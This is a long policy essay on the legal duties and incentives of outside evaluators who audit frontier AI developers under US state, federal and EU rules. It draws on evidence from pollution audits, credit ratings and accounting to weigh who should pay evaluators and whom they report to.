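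A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models wouldn't count, because it had nothing to do with legal compliance. A review of whether a developer follows its own safety framework probably would count, since California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. An evaluator could therefore need to register for one project at a company but not for another.

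Registered auditors must meet several conditions that the state can enforce directly:

- They can't audit a company if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as one.
- They can't evaluate their own work, such as a safeguard that they helped to design.
- The individuals on an audit can't seek or accept a job with the company during it. Nobody can work on the audit who held a relevant position at the company in the previous 12 months.
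- They must keep the information they gave to the company, and the documents that support their results, for at least 10 years.

The auditor gives its report to the audited company. The report must include the results with supporting documents and describe any matter within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its access. If the developer in the example had refused to hand over its testing records, the auditor would have to record the refusal. But the developer already knows about it, and the law doesn't require either of them to send the report to the state.

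The agency could still obtain some findings indirectly. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency may then demand information reasonably necessary to decide whether the auditor broke the rules. An investigator who wanted to know whether an auditor had ignored the missing tests would have to look at the audit records. But the investigation would be about the auditor, and somebody would first have to suspect a problem.

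An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, which it needs from 2029 to sell covered audits in California. The agency must first explain its reasons and give the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The agency can also refer the case to the Attorney General, but AB 1405 itself sets no fines. If the auditor is a licensed accountant or accounting firm in good standing, the agency passes the complaint to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing powers.

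Registration doesn't prove competence, and the state must publish a notice that it isn't an endorsement. Applicants describe their services and the standards they apply, and list any certifications they hold. The law does require the people on each audit to have the necessary expertise between them, and the agency can adopt further professional standards. The agency could therefore become something like a disciplinary body for AI auditors, but only for audits of compliance with state law.

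Legislators weakened the bill in some respects. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) prohibited knowing material misrepresentations in audit reports, but the final law does not. It partly makes up for this by requiring auditors to exercise objective judgement and sign a statement that they followed the rules. Legislators also dropped a clause that may have mattered more, which barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for such a job the day after finishing.

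### California's verification organisations

SB 813 became law, though some earlier commentary described it as a failed bill. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs and when it will suspend or remove them.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but no part of the payment may depend on the results. The IVO must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must take account of misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity.

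Each IVO must send an annual report to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods, relevant changes to its governance and funding, and any changes to the information in its application. It doesn't have to include findings about any developer, so an IVO that discovered the missing cyberattack tests could send the state a complete and truthful report without mentioning them.

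This makes some sense as a way to supervise a new profession. Officials can judge an IVO's methods without reading every client's confidential documents, and a developer may be more willing to hire an IVO that keeps its findings private. But officials can learn how an IVO tests models and who funds it without learning whether the models are safe.

No company has to hire an IVO, but doing so may help protect it in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the agency is relevant but not conclusive. The wording doesn't mention the audit's result, so a developer could cite an audit that had criticised it, although the injured person's lawyers would presumably ask to read the report.

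An IVO's approval has no official effect, so a California developer can release a model that an IVO has rejected. IVOs are therefore closer to auditors than to delegates, even though the state designates them, much as European states designate notified bodies.

California's governor has also issued Executive Order N-9-26, on placing IVOs inside AI companies, with recommendations due by 16 November 2026. Evaluators who work inside a developer would probably learn more than those who only visit, but under SB 813 they would still have no duty to report what they learn to the state.

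Other states are moving more cautiously. According to DLA Piper, a new Virginia law, SB 384, directs officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible and what effects it would have, and Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" and that California's laws are a first step towards future audit requirements.

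### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would come closest to giving evaluators the duties of a British bank's auditor. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it pending before House committees, where it remained in September.

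The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into two groups by their spending and revenue over the previous three years. A "large" developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million, would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. A "very large" developer, which has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion, would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO to assess it continuously, including its use of models inside the company.

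The IVO would report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would have several duties to the government:

- At least every six months, it would send an assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A responsible official of the IVO would certify that the report was accurate and omitted no material information.
- It would send another report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, that the fixes it had recommended would no longer be enough, or that the developer's account of its response was no longer accurate.
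- If it decided that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
- It could not knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission in a report or opinion.
- It would have to show the Under Secretary and the Attorney General its full report and supporting materials on request.

The Under Secretary could also order an IVO to produce an extra report, for example after a serious incident. An official would then be instructing an evaluator that the developer had hired.

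In the example, the IVO would have to include the missing tests in its next report if they were a material weakness. The Under Secretary would read about them on the same day as the developer. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion. The developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included this opinion within 30 days of the original report. If the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development or use for up to 45 days, and later orders could last 90 days each.

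This is faster than section 10A, under which an auditor goes to the company's board first. But the urgent duties would start only once the IVO had reached a conclusion, so an IVO that strongly suspected a danger could keep investigating until its next scheduled report without breaking the seven-day or 72-hour rule. A British auditor in the same position may have to report a reasonable suspicion, as the FCA's fine against PwC showed.

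The bill would also put pressure on IVOs to speak up by putting their licences at risk. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO could show that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer had failed to make them. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report real weaknesses, but also a reason to list every conceivable one, much as British banks file defensive money-laundering reports. The Under Secretary would then have to find the serious weaknesses among them.

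The IVO would have to make a much broader judgement than an accounting auditor does, because it would assess whether safeguards were "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweighed its catastrophic risk. An evaluator can measure how well a model writes malicious software, but it has no special authority to decide how many cancer treatments would justify a given chance of disaster. The bill would not delegate the power to stop a model to the IVO, since the Secretary would keep it, but a Secretary with little technical staff might simply adopt the IVO's judgement.

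Losing the licence is the main penalty for an IVO. The bill's fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, would apply to developers that broke the rules on access, assessments and reports, not to the IVO. Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about a material matter, which would cover a fraudulent report to the Under Secretary.

The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its obligations and followed the government's rules would not count as having committed wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a nonprofit might refuse to assess a model whose failure could lead to billions of dollars in claims. But the immunity would also cover careless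 assessments, so families of people killed after one would have no claim against the IVO.

The same immunity might not cover the lawsuit an evaluator is most likely to face. Suppose the IVO reported a danger, the Secretary suspended the model, and the danger turned out not to exist. The developer would want compensation for the delay, and the immunity probably wouldn't cover its claim because no catastrophe had happened. The IVO could answer that the bill required it to report, which would be a strong defence if it had acted competently. But British bank auditors have clearer protection against this kind of claim.

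Evaluators who audit developers below the top tier would owe the government about as little under the bill as under the Illinois model. The developer would send officials a redacted copy of the audit report, and the bill is inconsistent about whether they could see the rest. One clause gives them access to the redacted report, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Congress would need to fix this, because the second clause would close the largest gap in the Illinois model.

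The bill would also prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in matters such as outside audits and verification. Illinois could no longer require its annual audit. California's two laws might survive, at least on a literal reading, because their main duties fall on auditors and IVOs instead of developers. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois has already prepared for a federal law by letting developers satisfy its Act through federal standards that the state agency has designated as substantially equivalent.

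### The White House Accord

While the bill waited in Congress, companies made voluntary promises to the administration, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters.

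These auditors will report to a committee of the company's board. The Accord names no public body that will receive their findings. An auditor who found the missing tests would report them to the directors, as a lawyer for a listed company may have to do under the SEC's reporting-up rule. If the directors did nothing, the auditor would have no duty under the Accord to tell anyone else. The Accord's promises come from the companies, not the auditors, so an auditor who kept quiet would break no commitment to the government.

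Reporting to a board committee still has some value because it gives directors information that executives might prefer to keep to themselves, and lets the auditor raise problems without putting trade secrets at risk. Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could give the government a larger role. For now, a public body relying on these audits has to trust the company's account of what its auditor found.

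### Evaluators in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for regular independent audits, which Cooley compares with the Illinois ones. A platform may remove confidential passages before it publishes the report, but it must then send the European Commission the complete version and its reasons for the removals. Illinois developers have no equivalent duty to the state when they redact their reports.

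The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems, such as some biometric ones, to have them assessed by a notified body. As with medical devices, the body must report adverse certificate decisions to its national authority. But many providers of high-risk systems may assess their own systems, and the general-purpose models that METR and Apollo test don't need a certificate.

Developers of these models can instead follow a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions, and to report to the Commission's AI Office. The developer makes these promises and submits the report, so the evaluator has no direct duty under the code. The AI Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.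 Their duties to client and public body would conflict less, because the public body would be their client.

### Who receives the report and who can punish the evaluator

| Regime | Who hires and pays | Who receives the report | What the evaluator owes the state | Who can punish the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | A truthful signed report, but no duty to contact officials | Nobody under the Act |
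| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Usually the audited company | The audited company | Registration, independence and 10 years of records | The Government Operations Agency, by removal; the accountancy board, for accountants |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Any company that chooses to | The client; the state gets an annual report on the IVO itself | Accurate annual reports on methods, governance and funding | The Government Operations Agency, by suspension or removal |
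| FRONTIER Act bill, large developers | The developer | The developer, which sends officials a copy | A truthful signed report | Nobody under the bill |
| FRONTIER Act bill, very large developers | The developer | The Under Secretary and the developer, at the same time | Reports every six months, updates within seven days and urgent referrals within 72 hours | The Under Secretary, by revoking the licence |
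| White House Accord, from 31 December 2026 | The company | A committee of the company's board | No stated duty | No public body |
| EU AI Act notified bodies | The provider of the system | The provider; the authority learns of certificate decisions | Notice of refused, restricted or withdrawn certificates | The national authority, by ending the designation |
| EU code of practice | The developer | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | No direct duty | Nobody under the code |

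### Do whistleblower laws protect outside evaluators?

An evaluator with no duty to report its findings to the state might still want to. Whether it can do so safely depends on confidentiality agreements and whistleblower laws, and legislators wrote most of the AI-specific whistleblower rules with the developers' own staff in mind.

In Illinois, developers can't retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the authorities about a violation of the Act or about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from catastrophic risk. They also can't use contracts to prevent such disclosures. According to Latham & Watkins, a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many evaluators do this work, but they aren't the developer's employees. If the same definition applied at Anthropic's offices, it would cover an Anthropic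 researcher who assesses the company's models, but probably not a METR evaluator working in the same building.

Illinois may even have made outside evaluators' position worse. The Act allows developers to require confidentiality from their auditors, and it states no exception for an auditor who wants to warn the Attorney General. A court might refuse to enforce confidentiality against an auditor who had reported a serious danger, but the auditor couldn't be sure of that beforehand.

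The Act also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, which now prohibits retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan. This could help an employee of an audit firm whose boss punished them for going to the state. It would help the firm itself much less if the developer sued it or hired another firm the following year.

California's AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees only when they report on the auditor. A registered auditor can't stop its staff from telling the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency that it has broken the rules, and can't retaliate if they do. A junior evaluator whose manager deleted any mention of the missing tests from the report would be protected if they complained. If the manager had reported the missing tests and the developer had ignored the report, the auditor would have done nothing wrong, and the junior evaluator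 would have no protection under this law for telling the state.

The FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protections. It would let any member of the public, including an evaluator's staff, report a critical safety incident through a confidential channel. The Under Secretary would have to read developers' reports but could ignore the public's. The bill would not stop a developer from suing an evaluator who broke a confidentiality agreement by using the channel.

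Two older federal laws help in some cases, because they cover individuals whether or not they work for the company. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person from trade secret liability for giving a secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation. An evaluator who thought a developer had misled investors about its safety tests could rely on both.

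Neither law covers a danger that involves no violation. A developer might run every test it promised, publish an accurate framework and still have a model that an evaluator considers too dangerous to release. The evaluator would have no violation to report, and disclosing the evidence could breach its contract.

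## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

A public body can act only on findings that the evaluator is willing to report. Most 2026 rules and promises about AI evaluators let the developer choose and pay the evaluator. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored California's new laws on AI auditors, has acknowledged that this can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Nobody has measured the effect on AI evaluators, but researchers have measured it in older markets. The best evidence comes from factories in India.

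### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of the most polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's chimneys and waste water, and sends a report to both the factory and the state regulator. Auditors need degrees in relevant sciences and must renew their certification every two years. An audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file false reports.

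By 2009, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

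1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

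Towards the end, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system without telling the auditors beforehand. At those plants, 56% of the colleges' readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. Under the new system the gap was about five points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

The cheating was clearest in the figures for airborne particles. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to be legal but not so low as to look suspicious, compared with fewer than one in five of the colleges' readings.

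Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is because more honest reports changed what plants did only where the plants had reason to fear the regulator. Officials threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a plant was more than ten times over the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times over.

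### What the trial cannot separate

The researchers introduced assignment, central payment and the colleges' checks together, because they had too few plants to test each one alone. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the payer. The fee also nearly doubled when its source changed, which may have contributed to the improvement.

Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to work only in combination. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses, the plant can look for a lenient auditor. If the state assigns auditors but nobody checks their work, an auditor can invent the readings and keep the money, or take a bribe.

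The evidence on two parts of the new system is weaker. The pollution readings that auditors reported under it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus may have caused this, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants if a college had recently checked one of their other readings, presumably because they realised that somebody might check again.

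A pollution level has a correct value that a second laboratory can measure. Some AI evaluations are similar, since another team can rerun a fixed set of hacking tasks on the same model. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is different, because two honest teams could reach quite different figures from the same data. A second team with the same access could detect invented data, but would find it hard to prove that an evaluator had made every close judgement in the client's favour.

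### Bond ratings, factory audits and accountants' judgement

Bond ratings come closer to showing the effect of payment alone. Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging bond issuers, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared both agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was limited to bonds for which S&P could expect larger fees or whose issuers were less creditworthy.

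A general change in the economy can't easily explain this result, because Moody's serves as a comparison. The comparison is imperfect, since S&P may have changed its methods in other ways in 1974, but that wouldn't obviously explain why only the more lucrative or doubtful bonds benefited. Duflo and colleagues cite a later study that found a similar pattern in ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

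Big brands also send auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did, and fewer when they had visited the factory before. The study was observational, and buyers may choose to pay where they expect trouble, so some of the difference between supplier-paid and buyer-paid audits may reflect worse conditions at the factories where buyers paid.

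Evaluators can be influenced by more than payment. In 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. They asked half of them to imagine that the company had hired them and the others to imagine that a firm doing business with the company had. Those who imagined being the company's auditor were on average 30% more likely to approve its accounts, although no fee depended on their answer and they had no client to offend. The researchers concluded that much of the bias is unconscious, so an auditor can sincerely deny it.

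Gujarat's auditors must often have known they were reporting false numbers, and changing their incentives corrected most of the misreporting. Unconscious bias is harder to correct because people can't decide to stop it. It is also a bigger problem for evaluators who judge ambiguous evidence than for those who read a meter.

### When do reputation and liability restrain bias?

The evidence is mixed. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied American companies in financial distress and asked whether auditors who earned more from a company were less likely to warn that it might fail. They found no significant connection with either audit fees or consulting fees. They thought auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed their wish to keep a client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) therefore overstates the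 case when it treats research on financial auditing as showing that such incentives systematically bias the results.

Duflo and colleagues found signs that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also think a market with a few large firms gives better incentives, since each firm has more to lose.

These restraints depend on somebody finding out that an evaluation was poor. When a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit, its auditor is embarrassed and investors may sue the auditor. Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why manufacturers can pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their products without ruining its standards. The people who buy an electric heater are mostly the people it might burn, so they want a serious test. Weil, a law professor, points out that AI can harm people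 who never chose to use it, such as the victims of a cyberattack by a rogue model. Customers have little reason to pay to protect those people.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who now runs an AI auditing institute called AVERI, hopes that large business customers will demand audits anyway, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). These customers will probably want to know whether a model works as promised, but a bank buying a model for customer service has no special reason to ask whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

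Penalties for bad auditing can also be small or late. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Scholl notes that the accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after Enron, but governments have since avoided destroying another large accounting firm because so few are left. The rating agencies that approved bad mortgage securities before 2008 were penalized only years later, and never heavily enough to threaten their survival. Scholl thinks they would have lost their market share long before then if they had been strict.

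AI evaluators are more like Gujarat's auditors than the accountants DeFond and his colleagues studied. Few outsiders can tell whether an evaluation was careless, and a model wrongly judged safe may never cause a visible disaster. METR's reputation among researchers gives it a strong reason to be careful, but a market of commercial evaluators working under annual audit laws would include firms with weaker reputations to protect.

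### Making developers buy insurance

Weil proposes that the government require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would examine the developer, or hire an evaluator to do so, and would set the premium and demand safety improvements as a condition of cover. An insurer that judged a developer too generously would have to pay the resulting claims. The government would only need to set the minimum cover and make sure that insurers could pay, as it already does for car insurance.

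If the insurer were the evaluator's client, the evaluator would have no reason to please the developer. This arrangement also resembles Gujarat's bonus for accuracy. According to an essay published by the Institute for Law and AI, an insurer can also benefit from precautions that no single customer would pay for. For example, making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street saves money on every house.

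Developers would still choose their insurer, though, and a lenient insurer would ask fewer questions. Weil expects insurers that charge too little to lose money on claims. But an insurer could collect premiums for years before a claim showed that it had charged too little, whereas Gujarat's colleges checked an auditor's readings within weeks.

An insurer also has a reason to be accurate only about losses it could pay. Weil concedes that the most extreme risks would hardly affect the premium and that insurance alone cannot deal with them. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which no private insurer could cover. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a disaster has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would keep public oversight for the most extreme risks, but he argues that the precautions insurers would demand, such as stronger containment of models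 during testing, would also make catastrophes less likely. Insurers could cover many smaller disasters, including some of the $1 billion events that the Illinois law counts as catastrophic.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, prefers an insurance mandate aimed at catastrophes. The mandate would favour a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) and bar captives (insurers owned by the company they insure). Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also proposes a mutual, which would enforce safety standards and review incidents. Each developer would lose money when another was careless. But the developers would own the body that judged them, and they might all prefer mild standards for harms that the mutual doesn't cover. Trout and Dattani both work for the AI Underwriting Company, which stands to gain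 from more AI insurance.

It is also unclear whether insurers want the job. Some have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, and a government can force developers to buy insurance more easily than it can force insurers to sell it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models a business is running or whether its safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a way to verify customers' security. A mandate might give insurers the leverage to demand access, but they would have to learn much faster than they did with cyber risk.

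### Putting the money in a common pot

Koivula and Tlaie propose separating payment from the choice of evaluator, roughly as the Gujarat trial did. Leading AI companies would contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund, a contribution Koivula and Tlaie estimate at $10–50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. It would also rotate evaluators after a set period and give them a protected way to report attempted interference.

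Six companies at those rates would contribute $60–300 million. METR's donors committed about $71 million in six months, so the fund could support several organisations of METR's size.

The fund would stop a developer from shopping around for an evaluator or rewarding one for a lenient report. The fund would still depend on the industry as a whole for money. If contributions were voluntary, its managers would know that companies could stop paying if they disliked the fund's choices.

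A larger problem is that some evaluators depend on developers more for access than for money. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, and METR and Redwood admitted that concern about future access had affected their judgement when they reported on OpenAI's incident. A common fund can pay an evaluator to test an unreleased model, but it can't make the developer provide the model. The plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit and accept the auditor assigned to them. Without a similar obligation on developers, a common fund would do little to change how METR works.

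### Letting the state assign the evaluator

A law could let a regulator assign evaluators to developers and require each developer to give its evaluator access. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator and would have much less power to punish a strict one. They could still pay for the evaluation through a compulsory charge at a fixed rate, since the amount wouldn't depend on the result.

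Weil doubts that governments could supervise private evaluators well, because supervision takes the same expertise that governments hoped to get from them. This objection is weaker against random assignment, because an official who draws a name from a list of qualified firms does not have to judge which firm has the best hacking tests. The official would still need some way to check the firm's work. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did the checking.

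The list of evaluators would also be short. Gujarat's trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, while only a handful of organisations have tested frontier models before release. Many of these organisations already know the developers well, and an evaluator needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments reduce that expense but give the two sides more time to become friendly, which may be why familiar auditors found fewer problems in the factory audits.

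Assignment would also give politicians influence that the developer used to have. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump administration officials distrusted many AI safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. An administration that controlled the list could leave such groups off it, whatever the quality of their work, and another could exclude evaluators it considered too friendly to the industry.

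### Licensing the auditors

People who sell AI assurance often want the government or a professional body to decide who may do the work. Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the White House Accord does not define who is qualified to assess developers or what independence means. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. James and Chase Malackowski, co-founders of the assurance company AIQA Global, argue in The Korea Times that Illinois has required audits from a profession that doesn't exist yet.

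Licensing can benefit firms that expect to qualify by keeping competitors out, so their support for it is weak evidence that it works. But they are right that thorough testing raises an auditor's costs, and that a developer that only needs a signed report may choose a cheaper auditor. In Gujarat, competition had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements.

Gujarat also shows the limits of licensing. Its auditors were certified and had the required degrees, their firms rotated, and they could lose their certification for lying, but they still misreported on a large scale. Officials had come to regard the audits as useless and barely reviewed them, so auditors had little to fear. Scholl makes the same point about licensing using the American rating agencies, which had government recognition before 2008.

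Licensing mainly removes incompetent evaluators and gives the others a licence they could lose. The developer still chooses and pays the evaluator, so the effect of licensing depends on whether anyone checks the evaluator's work.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* takes the opposite view and praises the Accord for letting companies choose their auditors without a government licence. According to the paper, this flexibility should avoid the usual problems of licensing, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that break their public promises. But a company that hires an agreeable auditor has still kept its promise to hire an auditor, so FTC enforcement doesn't address the conflict of interest.

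### Disclosure, shareholdings and *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for the new profession. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on secure access to private information. The auditor would look at the whole company, including how it uses models internally and protects them from theft.

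The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors have more access and place less trust in the company's statements. The paper recommends this level soon for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. According to the paper, nobody can yet reach the third or fourth level.

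These levels would help readers judge a report, because even an honest auditor can be wrong when given little access, but they do not show whether the auditor is honest. To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs in either direction. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors and propose an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

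The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

Changing who pays evaluators would not remove conflicts of interest that come from owning shares. Many people with the skills to evaluate frontier models used to work for the companies that build them. Koivula and Tlaie note that former staff may still hold shares they can't sell yet. These evaluators gain when the developer's value rises, even if a public fund pays their salaries. A ban on holding shares in the company under evaluation removes this interest, but it also excludes some of the best-qualified people until they can sell.

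Disclosure tells readers about a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. AVERI, for example, has said that it takes donations from current and former staff of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Brundage told Fortune that these donors want more accountability. That may well be true, but readers can't easily work out how much to discount AVERI's views because of the donations.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran experiments in which advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins and earned more when the guess was too high. Advisers gave more inflated advice when their conflict was disclosed than when it was secret. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the inflation. A professional whose name is on a public report may behave better than a volunteer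 in a laboratory, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

### Why a new payer creates no duty to the state

All these proposals concern the evaluator's incentives, but only insurance, as Weil designed it, determines whether a public body learns what the evaluator found.

In the earlier example, an Illinois developer released a model without running the cyberattack tests it had promised. An auditor chosen and paid by a common fund would have less reason to play down the missing tests. But the report would still go to the developer for redaction, and the auditor would still have no duty to contact the state.

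Whoever pays the evaluator is usually its client. If an insurer hires the evaluator instead of a fund, the evaluator owes the insurer the work described in their contract. An insurer that learned about the missing tests might raise the premium or cancel the policy without telling anyone in government, and the evaluator's contract would probably forbid it to say anything either. Weil recognized this problem and proposed a law that would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. The insurers' duty to disclose would come from that law, not from their paying for the evaluation.

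Auditors in the Gujarat trial had to send their reports to the regulator under both the old system and the new one. Under the old system they sent false reports, so a duty to report does little good when the client can reward dishonesty. But the new system reduced pollution partly because the more honest reports went to officials who could close a plant.

Lawmakers can change who pays an evaluator without changing its reporting duties, and vice versa. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a very large developer would pay its evaluator, who would have to report to the government and the developer on the same day. The evaluator would have a clear public duty but a financial reason to be lenient, though the threat of losing its licence would discourage leniency. If a voluntary fund paid evaluators and no law required them to report, they would have less financial reason to be lenient but no clear public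 duty.

When a public regulator hires the evaluator, as the European Commission can do under the AI Act, the regulator is also the client. It can then specify in the contract what it wants to know, but the evaluator has to report other problems only if the contract or a law requires it.

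## Should a paid AI evaluator report to the regulator against the client's wishes?

Most AI evaluators have no legal duty to report alarming findings to an official, whoever pays them. A hypothetical case makes it easier to judge whether they should have such a duty.

Suppose a frontier developer hires an evaluation firm to review the safeguards on its newest model, including a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The developer has published a risk report that describes five tests that the filter passed and concludes that it "held up in testing". In the company's internal records, the evaluator finds a sixth test, in which testers got past the filter in 7 of 20 attempts. The evaluator asks the developer to correct the report. The developer refuses because it is building a better filter and doesn't want to alarm customers in the meantime. It also reminds the evaluator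 that their contract forbids disclosing confidential information.

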